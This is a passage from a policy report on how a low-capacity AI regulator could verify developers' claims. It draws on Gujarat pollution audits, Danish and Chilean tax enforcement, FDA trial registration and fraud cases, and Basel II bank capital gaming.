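Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors had reported that 7 percent of readings were above the legal limit, while the backchecks found 59 percent above it. Auditors had placed most of their readings just under the limit, low enough for the plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The table gives the share of particulate readings that fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

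| | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that share by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. They reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

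Plants under the new rules also polluted less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. This estimate depends partly on very high readings from a few plants under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine, but capping the highest 1 percent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

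The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The board's penalties probably explain this. When its inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 percent. Honest audits made violations easier to detect, but a plant slightly over the limit still faced little risk of a severe penalty. An AI agency that got truthful audits but could impose only small fines might likewise learn much more about developers' conduct without changing it much.

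Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, they could not measure the effect of each part. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers had not randomized its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without backchecks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report, and an auditor who hoped to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if assignment were not random.

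### Why extra inspections did little

The same researchers also tested whether the board could improve compliance by sending its own inspectors more often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), they doubled the inspection rate at a random group of plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. Inspectors cited these plants for violations more than twice as often as the others, according to a 2014 summary by Pande, one of the researchers. But the plants' compliance increased only slightly.

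The board had already been choosing which plants to inspect. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The random inspections more often went to plants with moderate violations, which the board seldom punished severely. The 2014 working paper estimated that the average inspection in the experimental group cost a plant about half as much as the average ordinary inspection.

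Suppose 10 plants in 100 are dirty enough to risk closure. Ten random visits will find one of them on average, but if officials choose which plants to visit and guess correctly half the time, ten visits will find five. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the board, although it knew enough to pick targets, had poor information about what most plants emitted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

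Random selection worked better for backchecks because auditors who could predict which readings the colleges would repeat could have reported those truthfully and invented the rest. An extra inspection, by contrast, was useful mainly if it found something the board would punish. This suggests that an AI agency with five evaluators should let them choose which developers' claims to investigate, but randomly select which pieces of an auditor's work to repeat. However, the Gujarat board could draw on years of inspections when deciding where to look. A new AI agency would have to rely on complaints, incident reports and employees until it had built up its own record.

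### Reports that someone else can contradict

Tax authorities face a similar knowledge gap with millions of taxpayers and cannot audit them all. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them. The researchers could then compare evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer, had also reported to the government with evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported.

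Evasion was generally low, except on the small fraction of income that no third party had reported to the government. The same people therefore behaved differently depending on whether someone else had reported the income. A worker who leaves out wages contradicts the employer's report, which the employer has a reason to file because wages reduce its taxable profit. There is no such report when someone is paid in cash for a weekend job.

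Even a thorough audit can miss income that left no trace, so evasion on self-reported income may be higher than auditors find. Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, avoided this problem by observing how Chilean firms reacted to the threat of an audit. The firms paid value-added tax, which in Chile is 19 percent of the difference between a firm's sales and the cost of its inputs. If a supplier hides a $100,000 sale to a manufacturer, the supplier saves $19,000 in tax, but the manufacturer loses a $19,000 deduction. The manufacturer therefore wants a receipt, and the two firms together gain nothing by hiding the sale. A shopper has no deduction to lose, so a store can hide a sale without anyone's help.

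In the main experiment, the tax authority sent a letter to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, saying it had selected them for analysis and could audit them if it found irregularities. Pomeranz compared them with more than 300,000 firms that received no letter. Tax payments rose immediately and strongly, but much less on sales to other firms than on sales to consumers, even within the same firm. Sales to other firms have receipts, which make evasion easier for an audit to detect, so if firms had been cheating equally on both kinds of sale, the letter should have had more effect on sales to other firms. The weaker response suggests that receipts had already deterred much of the cheating on those sales.

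A second experiment tested whether the effect spreads from one firm to another. The authority notified a randomly chosen half of 5,600 very small firms it suspected of evasion that they would be audited. Their suppliers then paid more tax, despite receiving no notice themselves, but their customers did not pay more. This fits the incentives, because a firm expecting an audit wants proper receipts for its purchases, and those receipts force its suppliers to declare the sales.

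Most Chilean firms kept their receipts in handwritten books that officials could examine only in an audit. Pomeranz therefore argues that it is misleading to describe value-added tax as "self-enforcing", as is usually done, because the receipts deter cheating only if firms think an audit is possible. But an authority with few auditors gets more from each auditor, because the threat of an audit at one firm also affects its suppliers.

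In both countries, a false report was harder to maintain when somebody with different interests kept a matching record. The official comparing the two records did not need to understand the taxpayer's business. Larkfield, the invented AI developer from earlier sections, also has business partners whose records could contradict its own. If it rents chips from a cloud company, the bill would help show how much computation it used and whether it ran a two-month test. A hospital harmed by a faulty model would have a reason to report the failure, and officials could then check whether Larkfield had also reported it and question the company if it had not.

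These partners are weaker checks than a Chilean buyer. A cloud company loses nothing when a customer misleads a regulator, but it may lose that customer if it cooperates with the regulator. A developer that owns its data centers gets no bill from a cloud company. The law can require these partners to report, as it does employers, but it would also have to leave them worse off if they report falsely. No outside party automatically has a record of how dangerous an unreleased model is.

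### Monitors and a pollution market in Surat

The Gujarat board introduced continuous emissions monitors, devices in factory chimneys that record particulates around the clock. In a randomized trial, the monitors alone had no effect on pollution. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, give the law as a likely reason. Only samples that officials took in person could justify a penalty, so the board could use the monitors to decide where to send inspectors but not to punish a plant.

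The researchers and the board then designed a market in which a plant's readings affected what it paid. The trial began in 2019 with 318 large coal-burning plants in and around Surat, all of which had to install monitors. Of these, 162 chosen at random joined the market, and the other 156 stayed under the old limits. Each permit allowed a plant to emit one kilogram of particulates during a period of four to six weeks. The board gave away 80 percent of the permits and offered the rest at auction, and plants could trade permits with each other. A plant that emitted more than its permits allowed paid a fine of 200 rupees for each extra kilogram, twice the maximum price of a permit. The board took the fine from a deposit the plant had paid in advance, which was 200,000 rupees for most plants.

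Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 percent less than the others. Part of this reduction came from a tighter cap on total pollution, which the board lowered in steps from 280 tons a month to 170 once the monitors showed that the original cap was too generous. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that the market reduced the cost of controlling a given amount of pollution by 11 percent.

Plants held enough permits 99 percent of the time, while only 66 percent had met the old pollution limits before the trial. These rates measure compliance with different requirements, since a plant in the market could comply by buying permits instead of polluting less. Enforcement also mattered. In the first period, the board fined a couple of plants for buying too few permits, which showed the others that it would apply the rules.

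The market also penalized plants for missing data. When a monitor stopped reporting, the board substituted an estimate that became more punitive as more data went missing, whether the cause was a power cut, a broken device or a deliberate choice. Plants in the market reported more of their data than the others throughout the trial, although the difference later narrowed.

An AI regulator could do something similar by treating a missing test as a failed one, so that developers could no longer conceal bad results by appearing not to have tested. The rule would need an exception for tests that nobody yet knows how to run.

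The advance deposit also helps a low-capacity regulator, which does not have to pursue a firm for payment. It works best for routine fines, because a deposit large enough to cover a $10 billion accident would keep most AI developers out of business.

Gujarat is setting up a second market for particulate emissions in Ahmedabad, and neighboring Maharashtra is developing one for sulfur dioxide, according to SciDev.Net's *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*.

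### What could work without an agreed gauge

In all these trials, officials could compare a firm's report with a physical measurement or a financial record. The work was also fairly simple. Gujarat's auditors had degrees in fields such as chemistry and environmental engineering, followed standard procedures, and used the same technology as the people who checked their work. Someone evaluating an AI model may have to decide what to measure, and two competent evaluators may disagree about what a result means.

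Random assignment and central payment remove a developer's power to reward a favorable auditor, whatever the auditor is measuring. Under the Illinois bill described earlier, by contrast, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Random assignment needs enough qualified auditors, and in Gujarat more audit firms volunteered for the experiment than the researchers needed. But if only two or three organizations can evaluate a frontier model, a developer will soon know them all, and assigning them at random will do little to keep them independent. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. Longer assignments would suit AI audits, but they would also give the auditor and the developer more time to grow close.

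A regulator can also use an auditor's price to judge whether the work was done. If Larkfield's cyberattack test costs $5 million and an auditor charges $500,000 for a report that includes repeating it, the auditor probably did not repeat it. Officials can spot this by comparing the invoice with an estimate of the test's cost, as they could have done with pollution audits in Gujarat. A central fund would then have to pay auditors enough to cover the work they are supposed to do.

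Backchecks are the hardest part to transfer to AI. They show whether an auditor is honest only if two careful people measuring the same thing would get nearly the same answer. A plant's pollution varies from day to day, but the colleges used the same methods as the auditors, and over many readings the random differences roughly cancel out. With an AI model, a second team might get a different result because it wrote better prompts, gave the model better tools or spent more on computation. If the first auditor found no dangerous ability and the second did, officials could not tell whether the first had been dishonest, careless or less skilled.

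Officials would also have too few comparisons to detect a biased AI auditor. Gujarat's auditors under the old rules reported pollution about 0.3 standard deviations too low on average. Suppose an AI auditor skews its results by the same amount, and honest evaluations of the same model differ by chance with a standard deviation of one. The chance error in the average of n independent comparisons is then 1/√n, so officials need about 45 comparisons for the bias to be twice the chance error. A Gujarat audit team with 15 plants made 45 visits a year. An AI auditor with four clients and one report a year for each would take about 11 years to reach 45, even if officials repeated every audit. Each report might contain hundreds of test scores, but scores from one model and one method tend to be wrong in the same direction, so they add less information than separate audits would.

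Paying auditors for accuracy would make this problem worse. In Gujarat, a pollution reading close to the backcheck was probably close to the truth. Where nobody knows the true answer, an auditor paid to agree with a second evaluator will try to predict that evaluator's conclusion. Both may then choose the conventional test and miss the same danger.

A narrower backcheck could still work. An official could ask a second team to rerun the auditor's test on the exact same version of the model, with the same settings, and compare the scores. The team could also check the computing logs to see whether the original test took place. The regulator would need access to the model and the logs, but not a theory of what makes a model safe. This check would expose an auditor who invented results, as many auditors in Gujarat did, but not one who honestly ran a test that could never have revealed the danger.

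## The record of drug regulation

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. Congress required proof of safety in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962. The company pays for the trials, picks the doctors who run them and knows far more about its drug than the FDA does. The FDA handles this gap mainly by having the company commit beforehand to what would count as success.

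### Choosing the measure before the trial

Before a large trial begins, the company writes a protocol that names the primary outcome, the main measure on which the drug will succeed or fail. For a heart drug, this might be the share of patients who die or have a heart attack within three years. The protocol also fixes the number of patients and the statistical test, and the FDA can object to any of it. The company then assigns patients at random to the drug or to a comparison such as a dummy pill, usually without telling patients or their doctors who is getting which. When the trial ends, the company runs the test it named, and FDA statisticians can repeat the analysis from individual patients' records.

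A reviewer must judge whether the trial measured an outcome that matters to patients, whether it was large enough and whether the company kept to its plan. The skills for making these judgments carry over from one drug to the next. The reviewer does not need the company's knowledge of how the molecule works, and a company that has misunderstood its own drug will probably fail the trial.

The advance commitment stops a company from picking out a lucky result, as an AI developer could by repeating a test until its model passed. Under the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of showing a significant benefit on any one outcome. If the company could choose among ten unrelated outcomes after the trial, it would have a 22 percent chance of finding at least one such benefit. If it must name one outcome beforehand and succeed in two separate trials, the chance falls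 to one in 1,600.

The FDA traditionally asked for two trials, but it has been accepting fewer. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined every new drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one. Without a second trial to expose a chance result, it matters more that the company named in advance the outcome it would measure.

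An AI developer could make the same kind of commitment. Before evaluating a model, Larkfield would file the tasks, tools and computing budget for its cyberattack test, along with the score that would stop the release. An official with little training could then compare the filed plan with the reported result, though somebody would still have to judge whether the test was any good.

### Heart trials before and after registration

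Researchers list trials and their primary outcomes in a public registry, so outsiders can also check whether they reported the outcomes they had promised. Congress ordered the registry in 1997, and the government opened it in 2000 as ClinicalTrials.gov.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onward. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

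Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If their researchers had been able to choose an outcome after seeing the data, almost half might have reported success, close to the earlier rate. Kaplan and Irvin also checked several other explanations for the difference. Researchers used placebos about equally often in both periods, so the later drugs were not tested against stronger treatments. Unpublished failures probably don't explain the difference either, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size.

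A before-and-after comparison still cannot show that registration caused the drop, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Ordinary heart care improved over the period, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute took a larger part in running the trials. Their list of trials suggests two further problems. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, so their researchers had planned them before the registry opened. About ten of the 17 early successes concerned measures such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which are easier to improve than survival, whereas most of the later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events.

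Large trials seldom find a benefit in other fields either. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that only 33 of 120 very large trials significantly favored the treatment on the primary outcome. The fall from 57 to 8 percent is therefore an upper limit on what registration could have achieved in this sample, and the true effect is probably smaller. The 12 trials with a benefit on another measure are better evidence, because they show how much freedom researchers would have had to choose among outcomes.

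### The duty to publish results

Registration shows outsiders that a trial exists, but a company can still withhold the results. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) reports that GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million in 2004 to settle a lawsuit over suppressed results showing that its antidepressant Paxil increased suicidal thinking in children. Congress responded to such cases with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which requires a trial's sponsor, the organization legally responsible for it, to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. The requirement covers most trials of FDA-regulated products after the earliest stage, but a sponsor can get a delay if the FDA has not yet approved the product.

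The requirement to report clinical trial results is among the easiest disclosure rules to check. The registry shows when a trial ended and whether its results have been submitted, so a program can list the sponsors that have not complied. A sponsor cannot legitimately avoid being listed by leaving its entry out of date, because the law makes it responsible for the accuracy of its data.

*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) describes such a program, written at the University of Oxford. By September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had reported results for 40.9 percent of them on time and 63.8 percent in total, which left 1,523 with none. The share reported on time had not improved since July 2018.

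DeVito and colleagues found that companies were more likely to report on time than universities and hospitals, with about three times the odds after adjusting for other differences. Sponsors with many trials also reported on time much more often than those with few. The US government's own trials had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4 percent. But once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. This could mean that companies hide their worst results, or that some of the companies had closed.

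People in the field disagree about how much of the failure to report trial results is deliberate. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary accuses companies of suppressing unfavorable results. Wicks and Clissold, who advise companies on FDA law, blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (2026). Public institutions also report poorly, which supports this explanation, since a university usually has no share price to protect. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found results in a registry for only 46 percent of 1,091 trials, though the law may not have covered all of them.

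Neither kind of offender has faced more than almost no risk of punishment. The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 in a single proceeding, and up to $10,000 more for each day the violation continues beyond 30 days after a formal notice, both adjusted for inflation. The government can also withhold research grants. In practice, the FDA first sends a warning called a pre-notice, then a formal notice of noncompliance, and only then considers a fine. As of April 2026, Wicks and Clissold had counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page, which has a column for fines, lists those eight notices and no fine for any of them.

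The FDA has chosen this restraint. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, petitioned the agency to publish its pre-notices and start fining offenders. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish the pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion. Yet when there had been only five formal notices, UAEM reported that they had been highly successful in getting sponsors to comply.

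A modest risk of punishment might be enough to make careless sponsors post their results. A year of daily fines comes to $3.65 million, so if the FDA fined one offender in a hundred for that long, the expected penalty would be $36,500. That could easily exceed the cost of the staff time needed to post a result. It would not persuade a company that expects to lose $50 million in sales if doctors see the data.

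The latest figures show at most some improvement. In 2026 the FDA reported that 29.6 percent of the studies very likely to fall under the reporting duty had no results on the registry, compared with 36 percent in the Oxford count. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) points out that the agency did not disclose the period it examined, which makes the two figures hard to compare. On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily.

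The FDA later sent noncompliance letters to two individual companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026, according to Russo (2026) in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*. One letter to Duchesnay concerns a trial of a nausea drug in pregnant teenagers and refers to "potential noncompliance", the language of a warning.

The FDA can also publish information it already holds without companies' cooperation. When it rejects a drug, it sends the company a letter explaining why, and for decades it kept these letters secret. FDA researchers reported in the *BMJ* in 2015 that companies' press releases had mentioned only about one in seven of the agency's statements in such letters. The agency began publishing batches of the letters in July 2025, and its plans for further disclosure also cover inspection records, according to *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap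 Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development* (Studna, 2026). An AI regulator could similarly publish the questions and objections it sends to a developer, after removing details that would help an attacker.

### Ranbaxy and the inspection of factories

A successful trial shows that one version of a drug worked, but patients depend on every later batch being the same. The FDA cannot test every pill, so it imposes a process mandate known as good manufacturing practice. A factory must follow written procedures, test its batches, investigate failures and keep records of all this. Inspectors rely heavily on those records, which creates an opportunity for fraud.

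Ranbaxy, then one of India's largest drug companies, made generic drugs, cheaper copies of existing medicines. A generic company does not repeat the original trials, so the FDA relies on the company's data showing that the copy matches the original and stays stable in storage. To test stability, a company keeps samples at a set temperature and measures them at intervals, such as three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary later admitted that staff had carried out some of these tests on the same day or within a few days of each other, and had reported false dates to the FDA.

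A Ranbaxy employee, Dinesh Thakur, exposed the company's fraud. In 2004 his supervisor asked him to check the data that Ranbaxy had sent to regulators around the world. Thakur could ask colleagues where the numbers had come from, and he found that staff had invented much of the data. He resigned the next year and wrote to the FDA. The agency had been reviewing Ranbaxy's applications for years, but every test report looked complete and plausible on its own.

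Even with an insider's help, enforcement was slow. The FDA blocked imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy drugs in September 2008, three years after Thakur's first letter. The company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies in May 2013, and the company agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties. Thakur received about $48 million under a law that gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers. Few employees would spend eight years on such a case if the law protected them from retaliation but offered no chance of a reward.

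Advance notice makes false records easier to maintain. The FDA usually arrives unannounced at American factories, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told lawmakers in 2019 that foreign factories generally had up to 12 weeks' warning. That is long enough to write missing records, destroy bad ones and coach the staff. The FDA had practical reasons for giving notice, because inspectors need visas and often translators, and may find the production line shut down if they arrive unannounced.

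In 2014, the FDA began a trial in India of inspections with no notice or only a few days' notice. Katherine Eban, a journalist who investigated Ranbaxy, reports that the share of inspections ending in the agency's most serious finding rose by almost 60 percent. That suggests advance notice had hidden many problems, but the FDA did not choose the factories at random, and the trial's managers also changed who did the inspections. The agency ended the trial in 2015. Congress ordered a new pilot in 2022, and in May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad. It said it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign factories as in American ones, even though the foreign firms had received advance notice.

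Falsification continues. In June 2026 the FDA warned about outside laboratories that had falsified drug data, according to *This Week at FDA*, a bulletin of the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). RAPS's *FDA cites Amazon and others for selling unapproved drugs* reports that the agency also cited drugmakers for violations that included false laboratory data. Like Gujarat's pollution auditors, an outside laboratory may depend on income from the company that needs the result.

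Besides reading the records a company prepares for them, inspectors can compare documents that different people made for different purposes, such as a test report and the machine's log, or patients' complaints and the side effects the company reported. The FDA also inspects how companies report side effects, and in March 2026 it sent Novo Nordisk a warning letter after one such inspection. The company had first replied to the inspectors' findings a year earlier and had written to the agency seven more times since.

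The equivalent for Larkfield would be an unannounced visit in which inspectors compare its published test results with its computing logs and engineers' messages. A developer could still delete files, but it would have to falsify several sets of records at once without any employee objecting. The inspectors would need a legal right to enter, which SB 53 does not give them.

### Studies promised after approval

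The FDA often lets companies sell a drug before they finish proving that it works, so that patients don't have to wait. A slow trial costs a company sales before approval, but it can protect sales once the drug is on the market. Suppose a drug earns its maker $200 million a year, and an unfinished study has a 40 percent chance of showing that it doesn't work. If a bad result would end sales at once, each year of delay is worth $80 million in expected profit.

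The main route is accelerated approval. A company shows that its drug improves an early sign, such as tumor size, and promises a confirmatory study of whether patients live longer or feel better. NPR's *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track* (2023) found 33 such studies that were due to finish at least a year after the FDA's deadline. Another four had not started after more than ten years.

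The FDA can also require a safety study after an ordinary approval. In 2021 it approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, although some of its own experts objected that the safety data were too limited. It ordered a study of 300 patients. Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that the company had enrolled only 21 of them by the fall of 2025, when the drug had been on sale for four years. Liver damage was one of the dangers the study was supposed to measure, and the FDA has meanwhile identified dozens of cases that the drug possibly or probably caused. In April 2026 the agency proposed to withdraw the drug's approval.

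Tavneos is an extreme case, and accounts of the overall record conflict. Hilzenrath found hundreds of studies behind schedule. But the FDA reported that companies met most of their obligations in fiscal year 2024 (described in Eglovitch, *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*, 2026). A study in *JAMA Network Open* found that companies had completed the required or promised work for nearly nine in ten drugs (summarized in RAPS, *Study*, 2026).

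These findings can all be true. Hundreds of late studies may be a minority of a very large number, and a study can finish years late and still count as complete. The FDA can also put a slow study back on schedule by extending its deadline. Averages mix routine studies, which a company has little reason to delay, with the few that could end a profitable product. Those few matter most for judging whether companies keep promises that are against their interest.

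A December 2022 law strengthened the FDA's position (Lupkin 2023, *The FDA recently gained more leverage over pharmaceutical companies*). The agency can now require a company to have its confirmatory study under way before accelerated approval, and it has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug. It used that procedure in 2024 to withdraw Pepaxto, a cancer drug. One expert quoted in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why journalists should scrutinize the FDA's accelerated drug approval process* called this a relatively easy decision. The company had already stopped selling the drug in the United States and its confirmatory trial had gone badly, so the case tested the procedure less than a popular drug with an unfinished study would.

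Requiring the study to start before approval is useful to a weak regulator, because an official can easily check whether a company has enrolled patients. An expiry date on the approval would go further, because the company would lose money by delaying and the regulator would not have to withdraw a product people already depend on. An AI agency that allowed a release in return for later testing would face the same problem as the FDA, and probably sooner, since businesses can build a new model into their products within weeks.

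### What the Vioxx lawsuits brought out

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. A large trial published in 2000 found several times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The FDA had the data, and in 2002 it added information about the risk to the label. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial comparing it with a placebo showed that Vioxx itself raised the risk.

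Tens of thousands of people sued. American courts have a procedure called discovery, which requires each side to hand over relevant internal documents and answer questions under oath. It gave the plaintiffs' lawyers the company's internal messages, which FDA reviewers do not get when they assess a drug. The lawyers had good reason to read them because they would receive a share of any compensation.

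The documents included Merck's analyses of two trials that tested Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal described these analyses in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2008. In April 2001, Merck's staff had counted every death in the trials and found significantly more among patients assigned to Vioxx. The report Merck sent the FDA that July counted only deaths during or shortly after treatment. This made the difference look smaller, since a patient who felt ill, stopped taking the drug and died a month later would not be counted. Psaty and Kronmal found that Merck did not give the FDA the fuller analysis promptly. Merck disputed their account.

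The FDA therefore had a truthful count of some deaths, but did not know that the company had a more worrying count of all of them. A regulator cannot request a specific analysis that it does not know exists, but it could ask whether the company has any analysis that reaches a less favorable conclusion. A false answer would be a separate offense, and much easier to prove than a bad choice of statistics.

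Litigation produced this information late. The analysis of the Alzheimer's trials appeared in April 2008, about three and a half years after Vioxx left the market. In 2007 Merck had agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims, without admitting fault. That was less than two years of Vioxx sales at their 2003 level. Companies also often ask courts to keep such documents secret, or settle before anyone has to produce them.

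The lawsuits also depended on randomized trials, the kind of evidence that drug regulation had created. Heart attacks are common, so a patient could rarely show that Vioxx had caused a particular one, and Merck won most of the cases that reached a verdict. Without the trials, the plaintiffs would have had little chance of proving that the drug caused heart attacks at all. Someone injured with the help of an AI model might get the developer's messages through discovery and still have no comparable proof of what would have happened without the model.

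### A large agency and a fixed product

The FDA had close to 20,000 employees before a wave of departures in 2025, including doctors, chemists and statisticians who have reviewed hundreds of drugs. Few AI regulators will have comparable staff. Small medicines authorities don't either, and many rely on decisions by larger ones. Even the FDA is short of people, with more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026). In 2024, the Associated Press reported a massive backlog of factory inspections, which had built up as staff left for private companies (cited in USC Schaeffer Center, 2025). With a fixed outcome, a reviewer doesn't have to match the company's knowledge, but somebody still has to choose a good outcome and notice when a trial departs from its plan.

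A drug also stays the same after approval. A tablet taken in 2026 contains the same molecule that the company tested years earlier, and the company needs the FDA's permission for any major change to its manufacturing. An AI developer can retrain a model, give it new tools or alter its instructions within days, and each change may affect what the model can do. A new trial for every change would often take longer than the version stayed in use, but with no retesting, a developer could pass the test with one model and sell another under the same name. A regulator would have to decide which changes are large enough to require a new test, and the developer would usually know more about how large each change is.

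## How banks, rating agencies and a carmaker gamed measured standards

A large bank supplies some of the numbers that determine how much capital it must hold, whereas a drug company can't choose the result of its trial. Capital is funding from a bank's owners, mainly shares and retained profits, and it absorbs losses before depositors do. Banks have reasons to keep it low. Deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue make borrowing cheap, and a bank that needs less capital for each loan can lend more with the same shareholders' money.

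### Capital rules built on banks' own estimates

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes capital standards that governments put into law. Its first agreement, in 1988, sorted assets into a few groups with fixed risk weights between 0 and 100 percent. A bank multiplied each asset by its weight and needed capital worth 8 percent of the total. Ordinary company loans had a weight of 100 percent, so a $100 million loan required $8 million of capital whether the borrower was thriving or close to failure.

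The second agreement, Basel II, tied the requirement to the risk of each loan. A bank with an approved risk model could estimate the chance that each borrower would fail to pay within a year (the probability of default), and a formula converted that estimate into a risk weight. The Basel Committee's current rules, in the *IRB approach* ("internal ratings-based"), still allow this with a supervisor's permission.

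The risk weights below come from an illustrative table that the Basel Committee published with Basel II. They apply to loans to larger companies and assume that the bank loses 45 percent of what a borrower owes at default. The last column shows a leverage ratio of 3 percent, a simpler rule that requires capital in proportion to total assets, whatever their risk.

| Bank's estimate of default probability | Risk weight | Capital for a $100 million loan | Capital under a 3% leverage ratio |
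|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | $7.4 million | $3 million |
| 0.5% | 70% | $5.6 million | $3 million |
| 0.25% | 49% | $4.0 million | $3 million |

If a bank halves its estimate of the chance that borrowers will default, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, it needs $1.8 million less capital for $100 million of loans, a reduction of about a quarter. On $50 billion of such loans, it would need about $900 million less, enough to support another $16 billion of lending. The leverage ratio requires the same capital whatever the bank estimates.

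The formula especially rewards small understatements of safe borrowers' default probability. Lowering an estimate from 0.1 to 0.05 percent cuts the risk weight by 10 percentage points, about as much as lowering one from 5 to 4 percent. The smaller change is also much harder to detect. Among 1,000 borrowers, reporting 4 percent when the true probability is 5 percent leads to about ten more defaults a year than the bank predicted, while reporting 0.05 percent instead of 0.1 leads to one more every two years, which is indistinguishable from bad luck.

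### What German banks reported

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared banks' estimates with what happened to their loans. Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, and 45 of the 1,603 banks in the study chose to use internal models. Supervisors had to approve the models separately for each loan portfolio, so for several years a bank's estimates determined its capital for some loans but not for others. The bank had to report estimates for both. The table shows averages for 2008 to 2012 from almost 297,000 yearly loan records.

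| | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The estimates that affected capital were too low in every year, through both a recession and a recovery, while the others were roughly accurate or slightly too high.

These averages cover different borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two banks in the same year, with one loan in each group. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default, but the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than the other bank's.

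Banks charged higher interest rates on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew which loans were riskier. This evidence is weaker because Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from repayment patterns and company accounts, and could do so for only about one record in 25.

Banks understated risk most where doing so most reduced the capital they had to hold. In the safest quarter of the loans under internal models, they predicted that 0.06 percent of borrowers would default, but 0.53 percent did. Banks short of capital reported lower default probabilities than better-capitalized banks did for the same borrower. Using actual default rates instead of the predictions would have raised the required capital for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

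Before approving a model, supervisors examined it and required the bank to show that it had already used it for at least three years. The approved models were slightly better than the others at identifying which borrowers would default. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new system, and supervisors would probably have noticed if they had. The problem appeared mainly in loans made after the reform, which defaulted more often than predicted. Loan officers may have stopped recording doubts that do not show up in a company's accounts, such as a poor opinion of its managers. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. An AI agency that approves a developer's evaluation method could face the same problem, because the method may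 have worked well only while nothing depended on the result.

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Some of the same errors could arise by accident, because a bank whose model underestimates a company's risk can win its business by offering a cheaper loan. But the higher interest rates fit poorly with that explanation.

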